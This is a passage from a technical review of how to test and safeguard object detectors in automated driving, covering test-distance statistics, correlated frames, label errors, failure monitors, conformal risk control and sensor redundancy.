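$$\tau = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A}$$

kilometres without one. Here $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable probability that an unsafe system passes by luck. The standard's example uses 33%, and lowering this to 1% would make the drive about four times as long. The formula works for hours too. Oboril and colleagues aimed for a million hours between collisions, and showing this with 95% confidence takes three million hours without a collision. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 3.4 years.

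If a dangerous event happens before the test ends, the car has failed, and the developers have to improve it and start again. They can't drive further to make up for the event. Suppose testers plan 3,000 encounters without a miss, but after one miss they decide to extend the test to 4,740 encounters and allow that one miss. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1% then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Sequential tests avoid this problem by fixing the rules for continuing in advance. But according to Betschinske and colleagues, sequential tests reduce the minimum distance only if developers accept a very high chance of failing a good system, over 90% in one calculation.

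The amount of testing required is just as discouraging when counted in frames instead of hours. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) calculates how many frames a test would need to show that automated perception is better than human perception. A system with two redundant parts whose errors are only weakly correlated would need 36.9 billion frames in the best case, or 117 years of driving at ten frames a second.

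### A safety case built on 67 frames

Salay and colleagues worked through a complete example on the KITTI dataset that shows how a shortage of data affects a safety argument. The hazard is a stopped car ahead of an automated car driving at up to 40 km/h. The automated car uses the PointPillars detector to find objects in laser scans, processing ten frames a second. Its tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and in the worst case a crash becomes unavoidable after five more frames without braking. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses during an approach that lasts at most 55 frames.

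Salay and colleagues expected more misses in crowded scenes, which they defined as those with more than ten objects within 40 metres, so they tested these separately. To allow for chance, they added a margin to each miss rate $m$ measured on $N$ frames:

$$m + 2.58\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N}}$$

This is the upper end of a 99% confidence interval.

| | Ordinary frames | Crowded frames |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
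| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Upper bound on the chance of 14 or more misses | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but the upper bound on its miss rate is much higher there because only 67 frames were measured, with three misses. The requirement of 14 misses in one approach then magnifies the difference. The chance of that many misses would be about one in ten million at the measured rate of 0.045, but it is about one in 500 at the bound of 0.110. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the final risk in this calculation, although they make up at most 4.3% of the total. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured rate, the upper bound would have been 0.059.

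The final figure is an upper bound of one crash in 4.5 million frames, or about 126 hours of driving. The true rate is probably much lower, since the calculation assumes a stopped car at every intersection and counts any 14 misses as a crash. But a safety case still has to use the upper bound, because the data don't rule it out.

Even that figure is too optimistic, because the margin formula is unreliable with only three misses. An exact binomial calculation raises the upper bound for crowded frames from 0.110 to about 0.154. With that bound, the chance of 14 misses in a crowded approach rises to about 4%, and the crash rate could be as high as one every 8 hours.

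The calculation also treats misses in successive frames as independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose 5.2% of stopped cars are unusual, and the detector misses these in every frame and never misses the others. The measured miss rate is still 5.2%, but the chance of 14 misses in one approach is also 5.2%, compared with less than one in a million if the misses were independent.

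### Why 300 frames can be worth 12

Correlation between frames also means that a test set provides less evidence than its frame count suggests. Suppose testers record ten encounters with pedestrians, take 30 frames from each, and find no misses in the 300 frames. The $3/n$ formula gives an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate, but it assumes that the frames are independent. The 30 frames of one encounter show the same person in the same coat and light, so they are nearly 30 copies of one result.

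The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how similar the results within an encounter are. It is 0 if the frames are independent and 1 if all frames of an encounter always give the same result. With $k$ frames per encounter, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.8, the 300 frames contain about as much information as 12 independent ones (300/24.2), which raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 1% to about 22%.

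A faster camera wouldn't help, because the effective number of frames from these ten encounters can't exceed 10/0.8, or 12.5, however many the testers take. Testers also can't estimate $\rho$ from a test without misses, because every frame gave the same result, so they have to take its value from other data. Counting encounters is simpler and safer, and ten without a miss give an upper bound of 26%.

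The same correction applies to the 159 critical pedestrians in Lyssenko and colleagues' data. If each person appeared in four labelled frames and $\rho$ were 0.8, the 159 would be equivalent to about 47 independent observations. Separate encounters can be correlated too, for example if they all come from one street on one rainy evening.

### Errors in the labels

The calculations so far assume that testers know which objects were present. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) checked this assumption for four datasets. Annotators went over each image in three rounds to mark every visible object, and at least 11 people then judged what each object was. Experts checked the old and new labels against a sample of the images. The original labels left out 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes.

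The KITTI figure overstates how many objects were missed by accident, because it includes areas that the original annotators had deliberately marked as containing unlabelled objects. Most of the other missing objects were small or ambiguous. Those that were at least 40 pixels tall and that annotators could identify with confidence amounted to only 2.4% of the original label count in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. Even 2.4% is far too much for a test meant to show a miss rate below 0.1%. The new labels still lack 11.6% of the visible objects in KITTI.

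The new labels changed detectors' scores a great deal. On KITTI, the average precision of YOLOv8-L, which was trained on the original labels, fell from 74.7% to 26.7%, while that of Grounding DINO, which looks for whatever objects a text prompt names, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%. Grounding DINO therefore went from well behind YOLOv8-L to well ahead of it on KITTI, although Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable across the datasets.

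Label errors are probably correlated with the detector's errors, since a person in dark clothing behind a parked car is hard for both annotators and detectors to see. This correlation makes label errors more harmful. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians in severe situations, and annotators overlook 50 of them. If the detector misses 40 of those 50 and 10 of the 950 labelled ones, its measured miss rate is 1.1%, but its true miss rate is 5%.

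Using detectors to find the missing labels only partly solves this problem. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on KITTI's pedestrians in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*. Detectors proposed boxes that the labels lacked, and people reviewed them. Of 330 pedestrians whose labels were missing or badly placed, one detector found 186 and another found 260. When the count also included smaller and less certain pedestrians, up to 66% of the errors remained. The reviewers saw only what a detector had proposed, so any pedestrian that both the annotators and the detector missed stayed unlabeled.

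### Severity isn't in the recording

The severity of a miss is even harder to label than the presence of an object, because it describes what would have happened if the car had not reacted. It also depends on the assumed manoeuvre. For the car directly ahead that BEVFusion missed in nuScenes, Kaul and colleagues calculated that avoiding a collision would take an acceleration of 10 m/s² by braking but only about 0.5 m/s² by steering. The miss therefore falls into the most urgent category or the safest one, depending on whether the next lane was free.

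Careful driving also makes it harder to see how dangerous a scene was. If a driver slows down for a child between two parked vans, the scene will count as harmless in a score calculated from the recorded speeds.

Testers can recalculate the severity as if the car had kept its speed, but this assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way. A pedestrian, for example, may have stepped into the road only because the car was slowing down.

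### The group nobody listed

A detector can pass a test on every slice of the data that engineers have identified and still fail on one they haven't. Suppose it misses everyone who is carrying a large sheet of glass or cardboard, and such people make up one in 2,000 severe encounters. A test with 3,000 severe encounters would include 1.5 of these people on average, and 22% of such tests would include none. If the detector never misses anyone else, its overall miss rate in severe encounters is 0.05%, which would meet a limit of 0.1%.

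Testing more slices also produces more false alarms. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as dark or light and wet or dry, produce 20 slices on their own and another 180 in pairs. If the detector is equally good on all 200 and testers flag each slice whose miss rate is significantly high at the 5% level, they should expect about ten false alarms.

Testers who check many slices need a stricter test for each one to limit the overall chance of wrongly passing any of them, and this takes more data. To claim with 95% confidence that all 200 slices have miss rates below 0.1%, they can divide the 5% chance of error equally among the slices, which leaves 0.025% for each. Every slice then needs about 8,300 encounters without a miss instead of 3,000. If the rarest slice makes up 1% of severe encounters, the testers have to collect about 830,000 severe encounters in total.

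Automated slice discovery searches more combinations, but only those that the attributes in the data can describe.

### What the RISC protocol measures

Hüger's RISC protocol, short for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, tries to spend a limited test budget on the most dangerous frames. A language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, first suggested risky conditions for detecting pedestrians in cities. Hüger reviewed the list and kept six conditions that simple signals could identify. Each received a weight:

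$$w \propto \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{overreliance}}{\text{detectability}}$$

Overreliance is the risk that good average performance makes people trust the detector too much. A frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of the conditions present in it. The weights range from 0.05 for motion blur to 0.23 for pedestrians close to vehicles, who may be partly hidden. For example, a frame with a crowd, small pedestrians and people close to vehicles scores 0.46.

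RISC used these scores to select the 200 frames described earlier. Of these, 98.5% contained a miss under a risk condition, compared with 34.0% of random frames. Most of that gap arises because only 36.6% of the full pool met a risk condition. If the random selection had about the same share, roughly 93% of its frames with a risk condition contained a miss, which is the fair figure to compare with 98.5%.

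Crowding could explain the rest. The 166 selected frames tagged for small pedestrians contain 2,210 labelled pedestrians, or about 13 each. A much better detector that missed only 30% of pedestrians would still miss at least one in 99% of such frames, if its misses were independent. Checking only whether a frame contains a miss is therefore a poor way to measure how well the detector did.

Dividing by detectability also builds in part of the answer, because it raises the scores of difficult scenes as well as dangerous ones.

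The lower miss rate per pedestrian in the selected frames (87.3%, against 95.5% in the random ones) is misleading too, because three of the six tags come from the detector's own boxes. Suppose two frames each contain ten small pedestrians, and the detector finds two in one frame and none in the other. Only the frame with two detections gets the tag. Its miss rate is 80%, while the rate across both frames is 90%.

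Hüger warns against reading the figures as a measure of robustness, and RISC requires testers to report which conditions the data barely cover. The pool contained only two night frames and three with glare, and the selection included both night frames but none with glare. The language model's output also included a slice for pedestrians at crosswalks, but Hüger dropped it because the simple signals couldn't identify those frames reliably. This may have been one of the conditions most closely connected with severity.

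To test whether misses concentrate in severe scenes, RISC would need tags that don't depend on the tested detector and weights that leave out expected difficulty. It would also have to compare miss rates per pedestrian or per encounter.

### Choosing test scenes by severity

Selecting severe scenes is still a sensible way to deal with rarity. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang et al., 2026) cites a Waymo study of 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Eleven rare scenarios, such as avoiding an out-of-control motorcycle, made up 0.03% of the data. Searching for them by random sampling would waste almost all of the effort.

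Xiong and colleagues trained a network that uses a map and the recent movements of road users to predict how risky the next few seconds of a scene will be. On one dataset, its area under the curve was 0.792, meaning that it ranked a hazardous scene above an ordinary one about 79% of the time. That is good enough to reduce the work of searching for hazardous scenes, but a test set selected this way will lack some of them.

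The method assumes that the detector performs no worse on the scenes left out than on those selected. There are two reasons to doubt this. The network works from a list of road users, so someone missing from the list adds nothing to its risk estimate. It was also trained on risk scores calculated from the movements that actually took place, and those scores already reflect the effect of careful driving.

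Importance sampling goes a step further and converts the results of a deliberately unbalanced test back into a rate for ordinary driving. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of encounter $x$ on the road and $g(x)$ its probability in the test. Let $M_i$ be 1 if encounter $i$ is severe and the detector misses the object, and 0 otherwise. The estimated rate of severe misses is then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

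Suppose one in 1,000 encounters on the road is severe, but testers make half of their 2,000 test encounters severe. To correct for this, they weight each severe encounter by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the detector misses 50 of the severe encounters, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.002/2,000, or 5 severe misses per 100,000 encounters on the road. A random sample would need about a million encounters to include 1,000 severe ones.

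The formula works only if testers know both probabilities and include every kind of encounter in which the detector fails. Suppose the detector always misses people in one unusual situation, which makes up one in 10,000 encounters on the road but only one in a million in the test. In 499 out of 500 tests of 2,000 encounters each, the situation never comes up, so the estimate leaves it out. In the remaining test, a single miss gets a weight of 100 and adds 0.05 to the estimate, which is 500 times the correct amount. The estimate is right on average, but testers don't run the hundreds of tests needed for these errors to average out.

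Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had applied importance sampling to road tests. A route has so many features, such as road geometry, weather and traffic, that testers would struggle to estimate the probabilities.

### Simulation and extrapolation

A simulator can produce as many severe encounters as testers want, and severity is easy to measure because the simulated car can be allowed to crash. But the results apply to real roads only if the detector misses the same objects in simulated scenes as in real ones. According to Betschinske and colleagues, current models of sensors and surroundings aren't accurate enough to replace road tests. Running more simulations doesn't fix this, because 30,000 encounters without a miss are good evidence that the miss rate is below 0.01% in the simulator, but don't establish the rate on real roads.

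Replaying real recordings avoids artificial images and lets developers check new software without repeating the drive. But if they change the camera or its position, the old recordings no longer match what the camera would record. Tests on a track use real sensors and real light, but the background is much simpler than on a city street.

Simulators and test tracks can cover only some values of each variable, such as a pedestrian's speed. Testers have to assume that a detector that passes at 1 m/s and 1.5 m/s also passes at speeds in between. Betschinske and colleagues review research showing that this kind of assumption doesn't always hold.

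Extreme value analysis uses near misses instead. Analysts record how close a car came to a collision on many occasions, fit a curve to the closest cases, and extend it to estimate how often a collision would happen. Studies of ordinary driving have produced plausible collision rates this way from far fewer miles of driving, though the results depended heavily on how the analysts measured closeness. The method assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This is reasonable for a driver who brakes slightly too late, but less so for a detector that works normally until it meets something it can't recognise at all.

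### Splitting the problem in two

ISO 21448 offers a way to divide the test into smaller parts. A car can miss a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van only when there is such a pedestrian. The rate of dangerous misses is therefore the product of two quantities:

$$\text{dangerous misses per km} = \text{triggers per km} \times P(\text{miss}\mid\text{trigger})$$

Testers can measure the two separately. If the results have error probabilities $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the confidence in the product is at least $1-(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$.

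Suppose the limit is one dangerous miss per 100 million kilometres. Testing this directly with 95% confidence would take 300 million kilometres of driving without a dangerous miss. Suppose also that in a million kilometres of ordinary driving, cars meet 100 pedestrians stepping out from behind vehicles. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error, the true rate of these encounters is at most about 122 per million kilometres. To stay within the limit, the detector may then miss at most 0.0082% of these pedestrians. Showing this with the remaining 2.5% chance of error takes about 45,000 encounters without a miss.

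The split test needs a million kilometres of driving and 45,000 encounters, but collecting that many encounters at the natural rate would take 450 million kilometres, more than the 300 million needed for the direct test. The split therefore saves driving only if the encounters come from somewhere else, such as a simulator, a test track or recordings from older cars. Testers then have to assume that the detector's miss rate is the same in those encounters as on the road.

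They also have to assume that the car doesn't change how often the trigger occurs. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that avoids busy roads because its detector performs poorly there. Conversely, an automated taxi that stops at the kerb all day may meet more people stepping out between vehicles than the cars that supplied the data did. And the product covers only the triggers that engineers know about.

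The standard also lets developers set a higher limit for misses than for injuries, because most misses hurt nobody. If $A$ is the acceptable rate of serious harm, the acceptable rate of misses is

$$R = \frac{A}{P(\text{exposed}\mid\text{miss}) \times P(\text{uncontrollable}\mid\text{exposed}) \times P(\text{serious}\mid\text{uncontrollable})}$$

A miss is "exposed" if it happens in circumstances where it could cause harm. Using the overall share of dangerous situations for $P(\text{exposed}\mid\text{miss})$ assumes that misses and danger are independent, so the safety calculation would assume what has yet to be verified. If 1% of situations are dangerous and the concentration ratio is 10, the correct value is 10%, and a developer who uses 1% will allow ten times too many misses.

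### A test that could refute the assumption

It takes much less data to show that a detector misses severe objects too often than to show that it almost never misses them. Of the three forms of the assumption, the easiest to refute is probably the one that rules out a positive covariance. For a yes-or-no severity, it means that the miss rate among severe objects is no higher than the overall miss rate. A test could work as follows:

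1. Before running the detector, testers fix the confidence threshold, the matching rule and the definition of severity. An object might count as severe if the car, had it kept its speed, would have needed to brake at 4 m/s² or more to avoid it.
2. Annotators label each object without seeing the detector's output. They start from the frame in which the object is clearest and work backwards, which helps them find people who were partly hidden at first.
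3. Each encounter counts once. It counts as a miss if the detector finds nothing for a full second after the object comes within three seconds' travel of the car, or after it first becomes visible if that happens later.
4. Testers compare the severe encounters with a large random sample of all encounters from the same drives.

Suppose the random sample shows an overall miss rate of 2%. With 500 independent severe encounters, the testers would reject the assumption if the detector missed 16 or more. If the severe miss rate were also 2%, this would happen less than 5% of the time. If it were 4%, the test would detect the difference about 85% of the time.

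If a fleet met one severe encounter per ten hours of driving, it would need 5,000 hours to collect 500, or 50 hours for each of 100 cars. Labelling would probably cost more than the driving. Testing ten named slices separately, with a correction for the number of tests, would require about 850 severe encounters in each slice.

Passing would be much weaker evidence than failing. If the detector missed 15 of the 500, it would pass, but its miss rate for severe objects could still be as high as 4.6%, more than twice the overall rate.

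## Can monitors, extra sensors or statistical guarantees deal with severe misses?

Tests alone can't rule out severe misses, so developers also add safeguards. A monitor can warn the car when the detector has probably missed someone, a statistical method can set the confidence threshold to meet a stated miss rate, and a second sensor may detect what the first one missed.

### Predicting a miss from the image

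Many monitors estimate how uncertain the detector is about each box and discard the doubtful ones. This can't help with misses, because discarding boxes can only lower recall, as Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*. Their method lets the user set a limit on missed objects, such as 1%, but the limit covers only correct boxes that the filter discards, not objects that never had a box.

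A monitor for silent misses has to look at more than the boxes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (KGFP), compare the internal features of a detector, YOLOv8, with those of DINO, a general vision model that learned from images without labels. For each image, KGFP works as follows:

1. It merges the detector's internal features from three scales, which serve to find small, medium and large objects.
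2. DINO condenses the same image into 768 numbers, and the merged detector features are adjusted in the light of these.
3. Two small networks turn the detector's features and DINO's into vectors of 64 numbers each, $u$ and $v$.
4. The monitor accepts the image if the angle between the vectors is small, as measured by its cosine:

$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The angle gets its meaning only from training. Zimmermann and colleagues labelled each training image safe if the detector had found every person in it and unsafe if it had missed anyone. Training then made the angle between the two vectors smaller for safe images and larger for unsafe ones. Two random vectors of 64 numbers each are almost always close to perpendicular, so an image unlike anything in the training set should trigger a warning by default.

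They set the cut-off so that KGFP rejected 5% of safe images, and measured the detector's recall on the images that KGFP accepted:

| Images | Recall on all images | Recall on accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of six shifted styles, including weather | 29.1% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the miss rate fell by more than half, from 35.7% to 15.5%. In bad weather it fell by only about a sixth. The other five styles are cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects and tattoos, which matter little for driving, but they show that the default warning often fails. The detector missed about two-thirds of the people in images that KGFP accepted. (The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for new kinds of images too, which its own results contradict.)

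The gain on COCO seems to come mainly from training on examples of misses. Three methods that look for unfamiliar images raised recall to at most 65.5%, probably because most misses on COCO happen in familiar images. The angle itself adds little, since an ordinary classifier on the same two sets of features reached 83.7%.

The label is a bigger problem for driving. It marks an image as unsafe if the detector missed anyone, so a person a few pixels tall on a distant pavement counts as much as one in front of the car. Crowded images also nearly always contain a miss, as in Hüger's test, so KGFP may have partly learned to recognise crowds, and a car that relied on it might slow down on every busy street.

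Zimmermann and colleagues don't report how many images KGFP rejected, and the car needs another way to drive safely whenever an image is rejected. Even on an empty road, a monitor that rejected 5% of safe frames at ten frames a second would raise one false alarm every two seconds on average, although in practice the alarms would probably cluster into longer, less frequent runs.

### Predicting only the dangerous misses

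*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) tested whether monitors can identify dangerous misses. The monitors predict errors from driving conditions such as weather, road type, time of day, brightness and blur. The paper counted a miss as hazardous only if the detector missed a car directly ahead, which happened in about 0.5% of its BDD100K test images.

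| Monitor | Hazardous misses it caught | Images with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 40% | 43% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Salvi and colleagues' rule-based monitor | 0% | 3% |

The neural network's result is less impressive than it looks, because flagging 77% of images at random would catch about 77% of the hazardous misses. Salvi and colleagues suggest that their own monitor had little left to catch because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector did badly. None of these percentages is precise, since there were only about a dozen hazardous images. But the result is plausible, because the weather and light barely differ between a frame where the detector misses the car ahead and the hundreds of frames where it doesn't.

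A monitor could instead check the car's plan. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a monitor for end-to-end planners, which are networks that turn sensor data into a planned path. The monitor, called RiskMonitor, is a small network that takes the planner's internal vectors for the path and the surrounding road users, and predicts whether the path will come within a metre of a road user in the next three seconds. A second version also receives the positions of each road user's predicted path relative to the car's.

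On nuScenes, between 7% and 8% of the plans from four planners came that close to someone. These count as collisions in the study, although the recorded car followed its own path and hit nobody. In 11% to 21% of these cases, the planner had not detected the object. With the alarm set so that it flagged 10% of harmless plans, RiskMonitor caught these shares of the collisions:

| Planner | Vectors only: detected object | Vectors only: undetected object | With geometry: detected object | With geometry: undetected object |
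|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 56.9% | 12.5% | 78.8% | 17.5% |
| VAD | 56.7% | 42.7% | 69.8% | 75.0% |
| GenAD | 65.8% | 48.3% | 77.0% | 63.8% |
| SparseDrive | 64.5% | 51.7% | 72.9% | 77.6% |

Without the geometry, RiskMonitor was worse at flagging collisions with undetected objects than with detected ones for all four planners. With the geometry, the gap remained for UniAD and GenAD but not for the other two. UniAD's later stages receive only the objects it tracks, so RiskMonitor gets little information about objects that UniAD misses. In the other planners, the internal vectors probably still contain information about some objects that were never given a box. The UniAD figures for undetected objects come from only about 40 cases, many of them from neighbouring frames.

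Flagging 10% of harmless plans would cause far too many false alarms on the road, so Xiong and colleagues also grouped successive alarms into events. The version with geometry warned of 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes at one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% at one every 30 seconds. The test set has only 50 minutes of driving, which is too little to measure performance at a more practical rate, such as one false alarm an hour.

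In a simulator, braking to a standstill after an alarm cut UniAD's collision rate from 64% to 24%, though the rate was still 56% against cars approaching head-on. Every simulated scenario was dangerous, so the test did not penalize needless braking.

### A threshold with a guaranteed miss rate

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a confidence threshold so that the expected share of missed objects stays within a budget $\alpha$. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues prove the guarantee for any loss that has an upper limit and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The share of objects missed in an image meets both conditions because it can't exceed 1 and lowering the threshold only adds boxes.

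Let the loss $L_i(t)$ be the share of labelled objects that the detector misses in image $i$ at threshold $t$. Testers have $n$ labelled images for calibration, and image $n+1$ is the next one the car will capture. If they also knew the loss for that image, they could take the highest threshold $t^*$ at which the average loss over all $n+1$ images is at most $\alpha$. If the next image is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, its expected loss at $t^*$ equals that average, so it is also at most $\alpha$.

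The testers don't know $L_{n+1}$, but it is at most 1. Putting in 1 gives a rule they can use:

$$\hat t = \max\left\{t : \frac{L_1(t) + \dots + L_n(t) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}$$

Assuming the worst about the next image makes the condition stricter, so $\hat t$ is never higher than $t^*$. Lowering the threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss at $\hat t$ also stays within the budget. For example, with 99 calibration images and a budget of 20%, the losses on those images may add up to at most 19, an average of 19.2%.

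The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that testers might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the rule on medical images of polyps with a budget of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so a single split often went slightly over budget.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to the confidence thresholds of object detectors, then uses the same approach to enlarge the boxes and list possible classes. Calibrating the threshold matters because many earlier conformal methods gave guarantees only about objects the detector had already found.

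No threshold can meet a budget lower than the share of objects that get no box. That share was 11% to 18% in the tests by Taylor and colleagues.

### The price of the guarantee at night

Taylor and colleagues set a limit of 20% on the share of objects missed. They used photographs of traffic in fog, rain, sand and snow. With a single threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each condition, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% in every condition and raised 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

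Night images were much harder. On BDD100K, with a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Recalibrating on night images brought the share of missed objects back within the allowed limit, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A tracker might remove many of these, but braking for the rest would be impractical.

These results are preliminary and come from a small study whose main experiments had not yet been done. The detector was trained on COCO's everyday photographs, and one trained on night driving would probably produce fewer false alarms. The car also has to identify the current conditions to choose the right threshold, but the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried couldn't reliably detect fog.

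### Guaranteeing severe misses specifically

Even with the right threshold, the guarantee covers only the average loss within a condition. Suppose 1% of night images show a pedestrian stepping into the road, alone in the frame. The detector could miss every one of them and add only one percentage point to the average loss, out of the 20% allowed. If a frame had 20 labelled objects, missing the pedestrian would add only 5 percentage points to that image's loss, instead of 100.

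Weighting the loss by severity seems like the natural solution. Let each object have a severity $s$ between 0 and 1, and let the loss of an image be the severity of the worst object missed:

$$L_i(t) = \max_{\text{missed } j} s_j$$

The loss is zero if the detector misses nothing. It never exceeds 1 and never rises when the threshold falls, so the rule and its proof still apply.

The difficulty is how rare severe objects are. If one image in 1,000 contains an object with a severity of 1 and all other objects have a severity of 0, a detector that misses every severe object has an expected loss of just 0.001. The budget has to be much smaller than that to be of any use. But even a budget of 0.001 needs at least 999 calibration images, because the 1 in the formula's numerator leaves a loss of $1/(n+1)$ when the detector misses nothing severe. (Showing a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes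 about three times as many clean cases.)

Keeping the expected miss rate among severe objects at 1% would require a budget of 0.00001, and therefore 99,999 images. Testers could instead calibrate only on images with a severe object and use the resulting threshold everywhere. They would need 99 such images, but if only one image in 1,000 has a severe object, they would have to search about 99,000 to find them.

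A single silent miss can also make the budget impossible to meet. If one of 999 calibration images contains a severe object without a box, that image's loss is 1 at every threshold. The formula then gives at least 0.002, twice the budget, even if the detector keeps every box it proposes. The testers could only improve the detector or collect more data.

If the loss also counts the harm from needless braking, lowering the threshold can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the rule can fail almost completely for such losses. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one remedy: replacing each image's loss at a threshold with its worst loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. A detector's most cautious setting keeps every box, so the worst loss would include the harm from braking for every false one.

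### Why two detectors miss the same objects

Two detectors that each miss 5% of objects will usually both miss more than 0.25% of them, the rate expected if their misses were independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, a study for NASA of computer systems in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the programs vote on the answer. Some inputs are harder than others for every team, so the programs tend to fail together even if the teams never communicate.

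The same reasoning applies to detectors. Let $q$ be the probability that a detector misses a particular object, which is high for a half-hidden child and low for a bus in daylight. Suppose that two teams develop their detectors separately but with similar sensors and methods, so that $q$ is the same for both. For one particular object, the two misses are independent, and both detectors miss it with probability $q^2$. Averaging over all objects gives

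$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[q^2] = E[q]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q)$$

The last step uses the definition of variance. The estimate that assumes independence, $E[q]^2$, is correct only if every object is equally hard to detect. Otherwise the true figure is higher.

Suppose 90% of objects are easy, with a miss probability of 0.01, and 10% are hard, with a miss probability of 0.4:

| | Easy objects | Hard objects | All objects |
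|---|---|---|---|
| One detector misses | 1% | 40% | 4.9% |
| Both detectors miss | 0.01% | 16% | 1.61% |
| Both miss, assuming independence | – | – | 0.24% |

The two detectors miss the same object 6.7 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Adding the second detector therefore divides the overall miss rate by only 3, instead of 20. Three detectors all miss the same object at 54 times the rate expected under independence.

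The second detector also helps mainly with easy objects. It cuts misses by a factor of 100 for easy objects but only 2.5 for hard ones. If the hard objects are also the severe ones, the concentration ratio rises from 8.2 with one detector to 9.9 with two. Nearly all of the pair's remaining misses are then severe, though the pair is still safer than either detector alone.

These figures assume that the car responds to anything either detector reports, including both detectors' false alarms. If the car required both detectors to agree, it would miss more objects than with one detector.

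### Different kinds of sensors

Cameras, laser scanners (lidar) and radar don't find the same objects hard. With $q_A$ and $q_B$ for the miss probabilities of two different sensors, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[q_A]\,E[q_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(q_A, q_B)$$

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* generalised Eckhardt and Lee's model in this way for programs that teams write with different methods, and showed that such diversity makes joint failures less likely. The covariance can be zero or negative. If a camera misses 20% of objects at night and 2% by day, while a lidar misses 5% at any time, both miss the same object no more often than independence predicts. If the lidar did worse by day than at night, they would do so less often than independence predicts.

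Some problems affect several sensors at once. A parked van can hide a child from both a camera and a lidar. If 1% of objects are hidden from both in this way, the two sensors together miss at least 1% of objects, however well they detect objects in the open. Faults in the car can also affect several sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of software that freezes or delays frames before the car combines its sensor data. It notes that methods for combining the data often assume that problems in different sensors are independent.

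Development can also make the sensors' failures more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which testing makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Similarly, detectors trained on the same recordings might share blind spots for situations missing from those recordings.

Researchers have tested how strongly the errors depend on each other in much simpler tasks. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* trained networks to recognise three-dimensional handwritten digits from different directions, which stood in for different sensors. The results suggest that errors can be correlated even when the networks use different data, but according to the paper, these results don't transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

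Researchers could use nuScenes, which has camera, lidar and radar data, to measure how much the misses of different sensors depend on each other. They would run a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same frames, count the objects that both miss, and divide by the number expected if the misses were independent, calculating the ratio separately for severe objects. The ratio would probably be too low, because the nuScenes labels leave out objects with no lidar or radar points.

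How the car combines its sensors also matters. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that merging all sensor data into one picture of the road makes the car depend on every sensor working. It recommends separate channels that can each drive the car safely, such as one that uses only radar and lidar. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than the number of sensors. By that standard, a second camera next to the first adds little protection against low sun.

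### Estimating misses from disagreement

A car can sometimes detect a miss as it happens by comparing data from different sensors. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) says that checking for missed objects requires a redundant sensor source, and uses an occupancy grid for this check. The grid is a map that divides the space around the car into cells and marks which ones contain something solid. If it shows an obstacle where the detector has no box, the car can brake without knowing what the obstacle is.

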